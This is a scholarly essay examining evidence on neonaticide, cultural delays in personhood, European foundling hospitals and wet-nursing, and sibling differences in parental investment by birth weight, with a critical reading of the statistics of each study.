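In *Murder of the Newborn* (1970), the psychiatrist Phillip Resnick argued that neonaticide is a different kind of act from the killing of an older child. Most women who killed newborns did so because they did not want the child, whereas parents who killed older children mostly had what he called "altruistic" motives, believing that death would spare the child suffering.

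Of 131 killings of older children, he classified 49 per cent as altruistic, 21 per cent as acutely psychotic and 14 per cent as killings of unwanted children. The cases came from psychiatric publications dating back to 1751, so they probably overstate how often mental illness was involved.

Later studies broadly support the distinction. *Child Murder by Mothers* (2005), which Resnick co-wrote, reviews 39 studies. It describes women who kill newborns as mostly young, poor and unmarried, with little or no medical care during pregnancy. Many lived with their parents and had hidden or denied the pregnancy. Mothers who killed older children were more often married, and about half of those in official records from outside the United States were mentally ill.

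Neonaticide is not confined to teenagers, and the typical age of the women who commit it varies by country. In American official records, most were in their late teens. *Denial of reproductive potential* reports an average age of 25.6 for 44 Austrian women who had each killed one newborn, compared with 29.6 for all Austrian mothers. Four other women, with an average age of 30.8, were responsible for 11 of the study's 55 cases.

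Wilson and colleagues also give a homicide rate for each age group of mothers, which the Canadian records lacked. Infants whose mothers were under 20 died by homicide at 18.7 per 100,000 person-years, compared with 9.1 for mothers in their twenties and 2.6 for older mothers. These figures include killings by men, and only 3 per cent of the deaths occurred on the day of birth. The sevenfold difference between the youngest and oldest groups is also too large for the number of future births alone to explain.

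Lima, Schechtman and colleagues (2026), in *Case Report*, summarise the best-known evidence on mental illness among women who kill children. It comes from a study of 89 women, admitted to hospital wards by English prisons between 1970 and 1975, who had killed 109 children. Psychiatrists judged 24 of the women mentally ill, but none of those who had killed a newborn. Illness was more common when the victim was at least a year old.

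Other samples are less clear-cut. Resnick (2007), in *Child-Murder by Parents and Insanity*, cites a Finnish study in which courts found 40 per cent of the women who killed newborns not legally responsible because of insanity, compared with 73 per cent of those who killed older children. *A Systematic Investigation of 16 Cases of Neonaticide* found that nearly all the women reported feeling detached from themselves during the birth, with hallucinations and gaps in memory. These symptoms may have been a brief reaction to giving birth alone and in terror, which a psychiatrist examining the women months later could easily miss. But the women also had a legal reason to report such symptoms.

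Mental illness is more common among mothers who kill older children than among those who kill newborns, as we would expect if attachment normally protects a child. Once a bond has formed, it should take something as powerful as psychosis or suicidal despair to overcome it. But the two groups also differ in age, marital status and circumstances, and nobody has followed the same mothers to see whether their risk falls as they become attached. The 2005 review found almost nothing to distinguish the women who killed newborns from the far larger number of young, poor women who did not.

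Many of these women may also not have made a decision at all. Resnick notes that they typically prepare neither to care for the baby nor to kill it, and many deny being pregnant or assume the baby will be stillborn. *Experiences and perspectives of women who have committed neonaticide, infanticide and filicide*, a review of women's own accounts, describes circumstances that include panic, denial and fear of an abusive partner.

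Lima and colleagues describe one woman who had hidden her pregnancy after the baby's father refused to acknowledge it and attacked her. She said she fainted during the birth and woke to find the baby in a backpack, which she then tried to hide because she feared arrest. An examination found no sign of psychosis. She later had two more children. Her lack of support and her later children both fit the theory of conditional care, but panic would explain her behaviour equally well.

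### When a baby becomes a person

In many societies, people do not regard a newborn as a full person until some later event. Brewis collects examples from ethnographies:

| People or place | When a baby becomes a person |
|---|---|
| Machiguenga of Peru | After it first nurses |
| !Kung | When its mother leaves the place of birth |
| Ifaluk in Micronesia; Bariba | When it receives a name |
| Enga of New Guinea | When it looks likely to survive |
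| Admiralty Islands | When it eats its first cooked meal |
| Marshall Islands | At its first birthday |
| Ayoreo | When it begins to walk or talk |

The delay ranges from hours to more than a year. These are selected examples, so they do not show what share of societies have such customs. Ethnographers also use words like "human" and "person" loosely, and people may acquire personhood in stages. Funerals can mark a similar boundary. The Roman writer Pliny the Elder reported that it was not the custom to cremate a child who died before cutting its first tooth.

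One interpretation is that these customs allow parents to give up a child. If a newborn is not yet a person, killing it is not murder, and the parents may feel less guilt. Brewis reports that where people kill infants well after birth, they usually stop around the time of a ceremony that marks a new stage of life. The other interpretation is that the delay protects parents from grief in places where many infants die of disease or hunger.

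The two interpretations imply delays of different lengths. If the delay exists to permit infanticide, it needs to last only as long as parents might kill the child, but if it exists to soften grief, it should last through the months when babies most often die. The Ayoreo did not fully accept a child until it walked or talked, which is far longer than the delay would need to last to permit burying a newborn. Among the !Kung, the delay was very short despite high child mortality, so neither interpretation explains both cases.

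The customs may also do little to prevent grief. Enga parents told stories in which abandoned children returned and forgave them. The anthropologist who recorded the stories thought they expressed the unhappiness and guilt of parents who believed they had to let one child die so that another could live.

### Grief in a Brazilian shantytown

The best-known dispute about delayed attachment concerns mothers in a shantytown in north-eastern Brazil, where a large share of children died. The anthropologist Nancy Scheper-Hughes argued in the 1980s that these women protected themselves by caring for their infants somewhat impersonally until the infants seemed likely to live. As Brewis summarises the argument, mothers withdrew attention from weak and hungry children, who needed it most, and this contributed to their deaths. Scheper-Hughes did not deny that the women felt these losses, but she thought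 they had learned a fatalism that made the losses bearable. She also thought that ideas of a universal maternal instinct or bond reflect a particular culture and period.

Marilyn Nations and Linda-Anne Rebhun, who also worked in north-eastern Brazil, replied in 1988 that Scheper-Hughes had mistaken the mothers' composure for indifference. They argued that the mothers were strongly committed to their children and spoke flatly about a death because the subject was painful. They attributed the deaths to poverty and poor medical care rather than a lack of love.

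Much of the argument was about *doença de criança*, or "child sickness", a group of symptoms that mothers took as a sign that a child would die and for which they did not actively seek a cure. Scheper-Hughes thought the diagnosis could itself endanger a child by allowing a mother who was not yet attached to stop trying. Nations and Rebhun pointed out that mothers applied it to children as old as seven, long after any delay in bonding should have ended. They believed that mothers mostly recognised the condition in children who would have died even with treatment.

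The age of the children is a good objection to delayed bonding as a general explanation, though it does not show that every diagnosis was right. To test the diagnoses, researchers would have to compare the death rates of children who received one and equally sick children who did not. Brewis observes that without such measurements, nobody can say whether the mothers' behaviour affected the death rate. An outsider may also see neglect where a mother has no options left.

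Both accounts are compatible with conditional care. Suppose a family can afford either medicine that would raise a sick child's chance of survival from 0.05 to 0.10 or food that would raise a sibling's from 0.80 to 0.90. The food raises the chance of survival by twice as much, so a mother who wants as many of her children as possible to live will buy it, even if she loves the sick child just as much. Reduced care is therefore poor evidence of weak attachment. A mother's grief also does not show that she gave the child all the care she could.

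### Rooming-in at a Russian hospital

Hospitals offer a more direct test, because staff can change how much contact a mother has with her newborn. In mid-1992, Maternity Hospital 11 in St Petersburg began encouraging mothers to hold and nurse their babies soon after birth and to share a room with them until they went home (rooming-in). *Effect of the baby-friendly initiative on infant abandonment in a Russian hospital* (Lvoff, Lvoff and Klaus, 2000) compared abandonment in the six years before the change with the six years after it.

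The average abandonment rate fell from 50.3 to 27.8 per 10,000 births, a drop of 45 per cent, or one fewer abandoned baby for about every 440 births. Ordinary year-to-year variation (standard deviations of 5.8 in the first period and 8.7 in the second) is much too small to explain the drop. Women were assigned to the hospital largely by where they lived, so mothers who were determined to keep their babies are unlikely to have chosen it for its new approach.

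The timing makes the cause hard to identify. The Soviet Union had collapsed months before the change, and the Russian birth rate fell steeply over the following years. If women with unwanted pregnancies became less likely to give birth, abandonment would have fallen even without a change in hospital routine. But economic hardship should have increased abandonment, so the effect of contact could also be larger than the recorded fall. Records from other hospitals in the city that kept the old routine would help separate these influences.

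Even if the new routine caused the drop, attachment is only one possible reason. A mother who nurses her baby for several days may discover that she can manage, or may find it harder to leave without the baby in front of other mothers and the staff. She might also take the baby home and give it up a few months later, which might not be included in a count made at the maternity hospital.

Under the old routine, mothers abandoned 50.3 babies per 10,000 births, so more than 99 per cent kept their babies. Most women therefore do not need early contact or rooming-in to keep a child. If these practices matter, it is probably for a small number of mothers who are undecided.

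### The dispute over bonding

The paediatrician Marshall Klaus, who co-wrote the St Petersburg study, had helped to start the scientific debate about early contact in the 1970s, when he and John Kennell proposed that mothers are especially ready to bond with their babies in the first hours and days after birth. In their best-known experiment, published in 1972, 14 first-time mothers had the usual brief contact with their babies and another 14 had 16 extra hours over the first three days. A month later, the mothers with extra time soothed their babies more and were more reluctant to leave them with someone else.

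The work helped persuade hospitals to stop separating mothers and newborns, but critics objected that the groups were very small and that later studies often found weak or short-lived effects. Mothers given extra time with their babies may also have realised they were getting special treatment and changed their behaviour as a result. Many parents came to believe that missing the first hours would do permanent damage, which the evidence had never shown. Klaus and Kennell later acknowledged that parents can become attached in many ways.

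More recent evidence supports a modest version of the idea. *Early contact versus separation* compared mothers who had different amounts of contact with their newborns, using films of them with their babies a year later. Mothers who had held their babies skin to skin or nursed them in the first two hours were more sensitive to them than mothers separated from theirs, and the babies were better at calming themselves. Rooming-in did not make up for a two-hour separation after birth. Maternity Hospital 11 introduced early contact and rooming-in together, so if that is right, the early contact may have mattered more there. But a difference in mothers' sensitivity is much smaller than the difference between keeping a child and giving it up.

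Adoption rules out a strict critical period for bonding. Adoptive parents miss the pregnancy, the birth and the first hours, and often the first months or years, yet they commonly become as devoted as other parents. Fathers and mothers whose babies spend their first weeks in an incubator also become attached without much early contact.

But adoptive parents have usually wanted a child for years, and agencies select them for their ability to raise one. Their attachment shows that people can bond with a child without early contact, but not whether early contact would change the mind of a frightened woman who has hidden her pregnancy and has nobody to help her.

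## Historical archives: foundling hospitals and wet-nursing

For centuries, foundling hospitals in much of Europe took in abandoned babies and tried to rear them. Levene (2006), in *The survival prospects of European foundlings in the eighteenth century*, puts the number of babies abandoned at about 120,000 a year in the mid-nineteenth century. Many of the parents were married, unlike most women who kill newborns. The hospitals kept a record of each child, so historians can study far more cases than any anthropologist could collect by interview.

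### How the hospitals worked

Italian religious orders began to open foundling homes in the thirteenth century. Ransel, in *Orphans and Foundlings*, repeats a story that the home in Rome opened because women were throwing babies into the Tiber. The best-known hospital, the Innocenti in Florence, took in its first child in 1445. A mother could place her baby in a wheel, a rotating box in the hospital's wall, and turn it to the inside without anyone seeing her.

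The staff entered each baby in the register. In Milan, according to The American, they also hung around the baby's neck a lead medal with the entry number, and recorded the clothes and notes that came with the child. *How much did we care?* (Freschi and Virgillito, 2026) uses Florentine registers that list what the hospital spent on each child, including its nurse's wages. Neither the Innocenti nor the London Foundling Hospital directly recorded whether the parents were married. Historians infer this from notes, or from whether the entry names a father.

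Babies had little chance of surviving without breast milk, so the hospitals hired wet nurses, women who breastfed other people's children for pay. In Florence, "internal" nurses fed new arrivals for the first days or weeks. They were usually unmarried women whose own babies the hospital had taken in. "External" nurses, mostly married countrywomen who had weaned or lost a baby, then took the children home. Their pay was less than one person needed to live on, but it made up nearly 30 per cent of their households' income.

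The London hospital, which opened in 1741, at first had far too few places. Mothers drew coloured balls from a bag to determine whose babies the staff would consider. Adrian Wilson (1989), in *Illegitimacy and its implications in mid-eighteenth-century London*, calculates that about two-thirds of the babies were turned away. Their mothers seldom seem to have tried again. Nobody knows what happened to these babies, so the lottery cannot be used to measure how admission affected a child's survival. From June 1756 to March 1760, a period known as the General Reception, Parliament paid the hospital to accept every baby below an age limit, and more than 15,000 arrived.

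### Deaths and disputed figures

Levene compared a sample of babies from the General Reception with all those who entered the Innocenti in two separate years.

| | Florence, 1777 | Florence, 1782 | London, 1756–60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Babies studied | 814 | 897 | 1,484 |
| Given up on the day of birth | 59% | 47% | 7% |
| Born to married parents | 48% | 32% | 30% |
| Died in the first year | 84% | 60% | 68% |
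| Died in the hospital's care at any age | 86% | 81% | 70% |
| Reclaimed by family or friends | 5.5% | 9.9% | 1.1% |

In London as a whole, about 35 per cent of infants died in their first year. Paris was as deadly for foundlings as Florence had been in 1777. Hrdy cites a first-year death rate of 86 per cent among Paris foundlings in 1781.

A shortage of nurses probably explains much of the difference between the two Florentine years. The Innocenti found external nurses for only 41 per cent of the babies who arrived in 1777 but, after raising nurses' pay in 1779, for 80 per cent of those who arrived in 1782. The 1782 group included fewer children of married parents, and such children tended to survive better, so a change in the kind of baby admitted is unlikely to explain the improvement. The hospital had also shortened the nursing period from 18 months to 12 to save money, and more children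 then died in their second year. Deaths in foundling hospitals therefore depended heavily on budgets and are a poor guide to what parents intended.

Some of the danger to the babies arose before they were admitted. In all three groups, babies of married parents were about 30 per cent less likely to die in their first year than babies of unmarried mothers. The London staff did not know which babies had married parents, so they cannot have treated them differently on that basis.

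Historians dispute several of these figures. Coram Story's *Illegitimacy, mortality and the Foundling Hospital* gives a death rate of 81 per cent for the General Reception and 61 per cent for the whole period from 1741 to 1760. These rates cannot both be right if they measure the same thing, because the hospital had admitted fewer than 1,400 children before the General Reception, and a rate of 81 per cent among the next 15,000 would put the overall rate at 74 per cent or more. Coram Story's *Admissions to the Foundling Hospital* reports more than 10,000 deaths among nearly 15,000 children, which is close to Levene's result. For Italy, David Kertzer and Michael White found that foundling deaths in Bologna fell sharply during the nineteenth century, whereas *Legal infanticide* argues that national figures were still grim at the end of the century.

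Admissions are also hard to express as a share of births. Adrian Wilson estimates that London foundlings amounted to roughly 10 per cent of the city's births during the General Reception. He counted only babies from London, because 43 per cent of the foundlings with a known birthplace in Levene's sample came from elsewhere. The Moscow hospital admitted 16,587 babies in 1890 and the one in St Petersburg 9,593, but dividing such totals by a city's births would exaggerate how often its own residents abandoned children. *On Preindustrial Child Abandonment* notes that the share can be too low because some abandoned babies died before anyone registered them, or too high because many were probably missing from the count of births.

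### Why parents gave up their babies

Adrian Wilson attributes the unusually high number of London foundlings during the General Reception mainly to a steep rise in the price of bread that began shortly before it. Free admission must also have attracted parents, but it cannot explain the whole pattern. The shortfall in London baptisms suggests that the number of foundlings there peaked at about 3,000 a year and then fell to about 1,500 while the hospital was still accepting everyone.

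In Florence, the share of foundlings with married parents rose to 72 per cent in 1792–94. Historians of the Innocenti, the city's foundling hospital, suggest that married couples turned to it when food was short or disease was spreading. Historians have disagreed more about the share in London. Most had assumed that nearly all the foundlings there were illegitimate, while Lawrence Stone claimed without evidence that most were legitimate. Levene (2003), in *The origins of the children of the London Foundling Hospital, 1741-1760*, concludes that up to a third had married parents, and that misfortune and poverty were common reasons for abandonment among both married and unmarried parents.

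A baby's sex made little difference to abandonment in Florence, where the hospital received 101 boys for every 100 girls in 1777 and 94 in 1782. In London, 62 per cent of the foundlings known to have married parents were girls. Couples may have preferred to keep boys, but more boys than girls may also have died before their parents could give them up.

Birth order is harder to study, because a register entry does not show how many siblings a baby had. Carlo Corsini got around this by linking the Innocenti's records to parish registers from two rural areas near Florence. He selected families that had abandoned at least two children, which partly explains why they gave up as many as 45.6 per cent of their live-born children. These parents still kept more than half of their children, so they were not simply incapable of caring for a child.

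A foundling hospital can lead a mother to give up a baby she would otherwise keep, because it raises the baby's chances without her and so reduces what her care adds. Suppose a baby has a 0.6 chance of growing up at home, and keeping it would mean 0.5 fewer other children. If an abandoned baby is certain to die, her care adds 0.6, and she does better to keep it. If a hospital gives it a 0.2 chance, her care adds only 0.4, and she does better to give it up. Foundling hospitals are too recent for natural selection to have shaped a specific response to them, but parents who cared about all their children could reach the same choice by reasoning.

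### What happened when the wheels closed

Provinces in nineteenth-century Italy closed their foundling wheels at different times, so Freschi and Molteni (2025) could compare changes in provinces that had closed them with changes over the same years in provinces that had not. Closure reduced abandonment by 54.9 per cent, infant deaths by 10.4 per cent and births by 4 per cent. If the 10.4 per cent refers to the number of deaths, part of it reflects the fall in births, and the infant death rate fell by about 7 per cent.

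In *When Mercy Became Planning* (2026), Molteni and Freschi conclude that married couples had been using the wheel to limit the size of their families, and that they had fewer children once it closed. Girls had been more likely than boys to be given up, and that gap narrowed after the closures. The comparison assumes that births would have followed similar trends everywhere if the wheels had stayed open. The more industrial north closed its wheels first, and couples there may already have begun having smaller families. But such a gradual change would not explain why abandonment fell sharply soon after the wheels closed. Evidently, many parents who gave up babies could have kept them, or avoided conceiving them, if abandonment had been harder.

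Molteni and Freschi see this history as a warning about modern baby boxes, heated hatches where a parent can leave a newborn anonymously. The Foundling Museum lists Germany, Poland and the Czech Republic among the countries that have them, and The Florentine counted at least eight in Italy. The United Nations objects that they violate a child's right to know its parents. Babies left in the old wheels died largely because of overcrowding and a lack of nurses, which a modern hospital can avoid. The numbers are also far smaller now. American parents surrender fewer than one baby per 10,000 births under safe haven laws, whether through a baby box or another route.

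### Mothers who had no choice

Some mothers in Italy were forced to give up their babies. *Sacrificed for Honor* (Kertzer, 1993) describes how church policies meant to prevent abortion and infanticide, and to protect the honour of unmarried mothers, developed into laws that required single women to surrender their babies immediately after birth. According to Publishers Weekly, officials recruited midwives to inform on illicit pregnancies. Many hospitals then made the mothers nurse other children in exchange for their own babies' keep.

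Levene's figures support this account. Unmarried mothers in the Florentine group of 1782 gave up their babies at an average age of one day, excluding seven older children who came from another hospital. In London the average was 40 days. English parishes could support unmarried mothers financially, and officials preferred to make the father pay rather than take the child away. Some babies also had to travel a long way to London, but Levene estimates that this added a week at most.

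The Italian rules applied only to single women, so compulsion could explain at most about half of the Florentine cases in 1777 and two-thirds in 1782.

In Paris, by contrast, officials used compulsion to reduce abandonment. In 1831, 24 per cent of the women who gave birth at the charity hospital La Maternité left their babies at the foundling home across the street. Reformers then forced one group of poor mothers to stay with their babies and breastfeed them for eight days, and only 10 per cent of these mothers abandoned them. The lower rate fits the idea that contact builds attachment, as does the fall in abandonment after a St Petersburg hospital introduced rooming-in. But pressure from the staff could also explain the Paris result, and Hrdy points out that nobody knows what became of these families later.

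### Wet-nursing as a smaller withdrawal of care

Parents also hired wet nurses privately. According to the Paris police, wet nurses fed 20,000 of the 21,000 babies born in the city in 1780. Rich families had a nurse live with them. Shopkeepers and artisans, who relied on the wife's work, sent their babies to nurses in distant villages. Some parents had the heir nursed at home and sent the other children away.

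Hrdy arranged these choices by how much they cost the parents and how many of the infants lived.

| Arrangement in eighteenth-century France | Payment | Infants who survived |
|---|---|---|
| Live-in nurse | Highest | About 80%, the same as with the mother's own milk |
| Village nurse for a year | About 90 livres | About 60% |
| Village nurse for six months, then a foundling home | About 40 livres | About twice as many as with a foundling home from birth |
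| Foundling home from birth | None | 10–20% |

In *Fitness tradeoffs in the history and evolution of delegated mothering* (1992), Hrdy treated wet-nursing, abandonment and infanticide as related ways for parents to reduce what they invest in a child. She argues that parents who used village nurses accepted a greater risk to the infant in return for something else they needed, usually the mother's labour. Most of these families probably did not want the infant to die, although nineteenth-century reformers called wet-nursing a legal form of infanticide, because they spent so much of their income on it. A Parisian artisan earned 20 to 25 livres a month and paid a village nurse seven or eight.

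The table does not prove that paying more made babies safer. Parents who paid more were generally richer, and their babies were probably already healthier. The third row is especially misleading, because babies who reached a foundling home at six months had already survived the most dangerous part of infancy. They would have done better than newborns even if the village nurse had made no difference.

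Wet-nursing also shortened the gap between births, since the mothers were not breastfeeding. Wives of butchers and silk-makers in Lyon who sent their babies away gave birth almost every year. Many had twelve to sixteen children, and one woman had 21 in 24 years.

The extra births could outnumber the extra deaths. A woman who nursed her own babies, had six over 18 years and lost 20 per cent would be left with 4.8 children on average. One who sent her babies to a village nurse, had twelve in the same period and lost 40 per cent would be left with 7.2, although each baby was twice as likely to die. This example leaves out deaths after infancy and the harm to the mothers, many of whom suffered from anaemia or died early. It also does not show that parents wanted so many children, since a woman who hired a nurse so that she could keep working may have regarded another pregnancy as an unwelcome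 side effect.

### Notes, tokens and the hope of rescue

The historian John Boswell interpreted abandonment more hopefully in *The Kindness of Strangers* (1988). He argued that before foundling hospitals existed, parents left unwanted children where other people would find them, and that families with too few children, or people who wanted servants or slaves, took them in. He believed that most of the children survived. Ransel objects that this contradicts everything historians have since learned about how infants fare in such conditions. But parents may have expected their children to be rescued, even if few were.

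Many parents left signs that they cared what happened to their children. Not Even Past describes a four-year-old French girl, Josette Pellotieux, whom a cook found outside a cathedral. The writer of a note left with her gave her name, begged for someone to look after her and explained, "It's necessity that makes me expose her". Many notes in the London archive also give necessity as the reason. Mothers there often left a coin or a scrap of cloth that could identify the child later. These tokens are weaker evidence of feeling than they appear, because the hospital asked for them. In Milan, priests or midwives wrote most of the notes.

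Parents' later behaviour is better evidence. Families took back only 9.9 per cent of the Florentine babies of 1782, but 81.3 per cent had died in the hospital's care. More than half of the survivors went home. That share was 38 per cent for the babies of 1777 and only about 4 per cent in London. Many Florentine parents therefore seem to have used the hospital as temporary help, although very few can have known how likely their child was to die.

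Ransel describes married French women who never meant to give up their babies. They left them at a foundling hospital, then arranged to take them back as paid nurses. To stop this, the authorities moved foundlings to other provinces, and many more died. By the middle of the nineteenth century, France was phasing out anonymous admission and paying poor unmarried mothers to rear their own children. The fraud suggests that a modest regular payment was enough to let some families keep a child.

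### Infanticide inferred from baptisms

Foundling registers list only the babies who were brought in alive. The historian Gregory Hanlon believes that married couples in early modern Europe also killed many newborns in secret. In *Routine Infanticide in the West 1500–1800* (2016), he looked for evidence of these deaths in parish registers by checking whether the sex ratio at baptism differed from the normal 105 boys to 100 girls.

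His book *Death Control in the West* (2023) extends the method to many communities in Italy, France and England. Brea-Martínez's (2024) review singles out the Tuscan village of Montefollonico, where the registers list between 150 and 250 boys per 100 girls in some periods, especially when grain was expensive. According to Cecchinato's (2024) review, the book concludes overall that 30 to 40 per cent of newborns were killed, by smothering or deliberate neglect.

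Brea-Martínez objects that sex ratios from small samples vary widely by chance. If a village recorded only 100 baptisms, anything from about 71 to 156 boys per 100 girls would be unremarkable. A ratio of 250 would be very unlikely by chance, but less so if a researcher picked the most extreme of many periods.

The ratios also cannot establish a figure as high as 30 to 40 per cent. If parents killed only girls, even a ratio of 250 boys per 100 girls would mean that they killed 28 per cent of all newborns. For the figure to be higher, parents must have killed many boys too, and a sex ratio cannot show deaths that affect boys and girls equally.

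The link with hunger is also less clear than it appears in Montefollonico. In Siena in the 1680s, the ratio was skewed even when good harvests made grain cheap. Hanlon argues that low prices led landowners to plant less, which left peasants without work. He may be right, but if both high and low prices count as signs of hardship, we cannot use prices to test the theory.

Cecchinato complains that nobody can check the book's tables because they lack archive references, but still thinks they leave few explanations other than systematic infanticide. Abandonment is another possible explanation, since parents who left a newborn girl at a foundling hospital's wheel before she was baptised would have kept her off the village register without killing her.

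## Family studies: birth weight, disability and unequal treatment of siblings

Brewis notes that deformity is the most common sign across cultures that a newborn is at risk of infanticide. In rich countries today, most parents keep a small or sickly baby, but they still have to divide their time, money and patience among their children. Economists call the division reinforcing if the stronger child gets more, because this widens the gap at birth, and compensating if the weaker child gets more. Either could be conditional care in the evolutionary sense, depending on which child benefits more from the extra care.

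Most studies use birth weight to measure a child's starting point because parents know it and can't change it after the birth. Doctors define low birth weight as under 2,500 grams.

### Why researchers compare siblings

*Child Wantedness and Low Weight at Birth*, a study of Roma mothers, reports that the odds of ever having been breastfed were about 6.5 times as high for babies above 2,500 grams as for smaller ones. The difference in breastfeeding rates may be smaller than this ratio suggests. If mothers had breastfed 80 per cent of the smaller babies, for example, the same ratio would mean that they breastfed 96 per cent of the others. The study also compares children from different families, so the gap may partly reflect poverty or illness in the mother, which may both lower birth weight and make breastfeeding harder.

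An invented example shows how this can mislead. Two well-off mothers nurse each of their children for 30 weeks, and two poor mothers nurse each of theirs for 10.

| Family | First child | Second child |
|---|---|---|
| A, well-off | Normal weight, 30 weeks | Normal weight, 30 weeks |
| B, well-off | Normal weight, 30 weeks | Low weight, 30 weeks |
| C, poor | Normal weight, 10 weeks | Low weight, 10 weeks |
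| D, poor | Low weight, 10 weeks | Low weight, 10 weeks |

Children of normal weight get 25 weeks on average and those of low weight get 15, although no mother treats her children differently. Comparing siblings in families B and C correctly shows no difference. Families A and D contribute nothing to this comparison because the siblings in each do not differ in weight, so even a large survey may contain few useful pairs.

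Siblings also differ in age, and their mother may have been poorer or more alone when one of them was born. Twins share these circumstances, but even comparing twins cannot show whether a baby received less because its mother was less willing to give or because it was less able to take. A very premature baby often cannot suck properly, so its mother may breastfeed it less even though she tries harder.

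### Preterm twins and mothers' resources

The best-known study of mothers' preferences, Janet Mann's *Nurturance or Negligence* (1992), followed seven pairs of twins born very early and very small. Mann watched each mother at home with both babies awake and the father absent. She recorded how much the mother kissed, held, soothed, talked to, played with and looked at each twin. Separate medical and developmental assessments established which twin was healthier. At four months, about half the mothers gave more of this attention to the healthier twin and the rest showed no preference. At eight months, all seven favoured the healthier twin.

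If each mother had been equally likely to favour either twin, the probability of all seven favouring the healthier one would have been 1 in 128. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, but seven families are too few to show how common the preference is. Kisses and talk are also only part of a mother's care, and a sick twin may get more of her time for feeding, medicine and hospital visits.

The timing also fits poorly with the idea that mothers assess an infant's prospects and withdraw care early. These mothers had already cared for both twins through the most dangerous months, and the preference for the healthier twin became widespread only afterwards. A healthier eight-month-old probably smiles and babbles more, and the mother may simply be responding to that.

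Other research on twins is less consistent. *Mother-Twin Interaction during Early Childhood* cites work by Minde and colleagues in which mothers of very ill preterm twins preferred the sturdier one, but also a study by Goshen-Gottstein in which mothers' preferences fluctuated over time. If preferences fluctuate, one or two visits may capture only a temporary one. According to *Role of Parental Attitudes in the Development of Temperament in Twins*, parents may respond more warmly to the heavier twin, but mothers respond most warmly to sons of low birth weight.

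Beaulieu and Bugental (2008), in *Contingent parental investment*, proposed that a mother's response to a high-risk infant depends on her resources. Mothers with few resources invested less in premature infants than in low-risk infants, while mothers with ample resources invested more in premature infants. This could explain why studies that average over all mothers find little difference.

The meaning of the result depends on what counts as a resource. Beaulieu and Bugental cite the Beck Depression Inventory, a questionnaire on symptoms of depression, but a mother's mood is a different kind of resource from her income. If low mood counts as a lack of resources, the result has a simpler explanation. A depressed mother may find it hard to respond to any baby, especially a premature one whose signals are faint. The baby's illness may also have contributed to her depression.

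### Birth weight in American surveys

Datar, Kilburn and Loughran (2010), in *Endowments and Parental Investments in Infancy*, compared American siblings on breastfeeding, routine check-ups, immunisation and preschool attendance. Children of normal birth weight were 5 to 11 per cent more likely to receive these than their low-birth-weight siblings. Favouritism may not explain all of the difference, since a frail baby may be unable to nurse or may have its vaccinations delayed on medical advice.

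Another result is harder to explain this way. A child of normal weight was more likely to get check-ups and immunisations if it had more low-birth-weight siblings. A sibling's frailty does not make a healthy child easier to vaccinate, so parents may have been shifting effort towards the child with better prospects. But they may equally have learned to use the clinic because of the frail child and then taken their other children too.

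The evidence for reinforcement also depended on how the researchers measured weight. Hsin (2012), in *Is Biology Destiny?*, notes that Datar and colleagues found reinforcement when they divided children at the 2,500-gram threshold, but little when they used weight as a continuous scale. Parents or doctors may be responding to the label "low birth weight" more than to the baby's size.

Studies of American twins give less support to reinforcement. In 2009 the economists Douglas Almond and Janet Currie found that parents worried more about whether a low-birth-weight twin would be ready for school, but did not treat the twins differently in breastfeeding, check-ups, affection or discipline. In *Low Birth Weight and Parental Investment* (2013), Lynch and Brooks studied 8,550 children and 1,450 twins, and doubted that parents give less to unhealthy children because they expect a lower return. Both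 teams used the same national survey of children born in 2001, so their findings do not independently confirm each other.

All of these measures cover things a parent gives to one child at a time. Loughran, Datar and Kilburn, in *The Response of Household Parental Investment to Child Endowments*, looked at what siblings share, such as neighbourhood and family size, and found that these compensated for low birth weight. Having fewer other children in order to look after a frail one is a very large investment by Trivers's definition, but it would not appear in a comparison of siblings' vaccinations. Parents may also stop having children for other reasons, such as fear of another premature birth.

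*The Production of Human Capital* (Aizer and Cunha, 2012) found that parents invested more in children with better endowments, and that this tendency was stronger in larger families. The rule for giving care would predict this if each hour spent on one child takes more from the others when resources are divided among more children.

### Mothers' education

The sociologist Dalton Conley suggested in 2008 that the direction of unequal treatment depends on class, and he compared equality between siblings to a luxury good. A poor family that divides its money evenly may give no child enough to succeed, so its safest course is to concentrate on the most able child, who may later help the others. A rich family can give every child enough and still have something extra for the one who is struggling.

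Hsin tested the idea with diaries from 758 pairs of American siblings. The diaries recorded what each child did on one weekday and one weekend day in 1997, and who was there. Across all the pairs, birth weight made no clear difference to how much time a child spent with its mother. Among the 297 pairs in which both children were under six, the relationship between birth weight and time with the mother depended on the mother's education.

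Mothers who had finished college gave a child in the lightest tenth by birth weight about 0.65 standard deviations more time than a child of median birth weight, or roughly 12 hours a week based on the standard deviation for the whole sample. For reading, play and homework, they favoured the lighter child by nearly a full standard deviation. Mothers with 12 years of schooling or less gave more total time to the heavier child, but by at most 0.17 standard deviations, or about three hours a week.

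These figures fit both Conley's theory and the results of Beaulieu and Bugental, but they are fragile. When Hsin restricted the sample to siblings born within three years of each other, the pattern was no longer statistically clear. Only 67 pairs had one low-birth-weight child and one of normal weight. One version of the analysis implies that college graduates gave the low-birth-weight child almost 3.5 standard deviations more time, or about 66 hours a week, although the average child spent only 46 hours a week with its mother. The simplest version implies an advantage of about a third of a standard deviation when both children were under six.

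Hsin also offers an explanation that doesn't require mothers to weigh a child's future. Small babies tend to grow into children with more health and behaviour problems, and a mother already under strain may spend more time with whichever child is easier. It is impossible to tell from the diaries whether a mother is doing this or following a deliberate strategy.

Grätz and Torche (2016), in *Compensation or Reinforcement?*, found something close to the opposite among American twins. Advantaged parents gave more mental stimulation to the twin with higher early ability, while lower-class parents did not respond to differences in ability. Parents' responses to birth weight did not vary by class. Parents may compensate for poor health but encourage talent, or abler toddlers may prompt more stimulation themselves, for example by asking for books. The extra stimulation had little effect on the twins'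 later performance, so it did not widen the gap between them much.

### Where more children die

Datar, Ghosh and Sood (2007), in *Mortality Risks, Health Endowments, and Parental Investments in Infancy*, compared siblings in rural India. Parents favoured the healthier child where the general risk of death was high, but not where it was low.

An invented example shows why this could happen even if parents value their children equally. Suppose a vaccine prevents a disease that would otherwise kill one child in ten. In a dangerous district, a small baby has a 0.5 chance of surviving everything else and a large one has a 0.8 chance, so the vaccine raises the small baby's chance of survival by 0.05 and the large one's by 0.08. In a safer district, where the two chances are 0.94 and 0.98, the vaccine helps both babies almost equally. Parents who can take only one child to the clinic therefore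 have a reason to choose the larger baby in the dangerous district, but hardly any in the safer one.

Of these studies, the Indian one comes closest to testing the evolutionary rule, because it relates unequal care to the risk of death. But districts where that risk is high are also poorer and further from clinics, and such surveys usually rely on a mother's memory of whether her baby was small. If mothers are more likely to remember a baby as small when it later did badly, the link between size and care will look stronger than it was.

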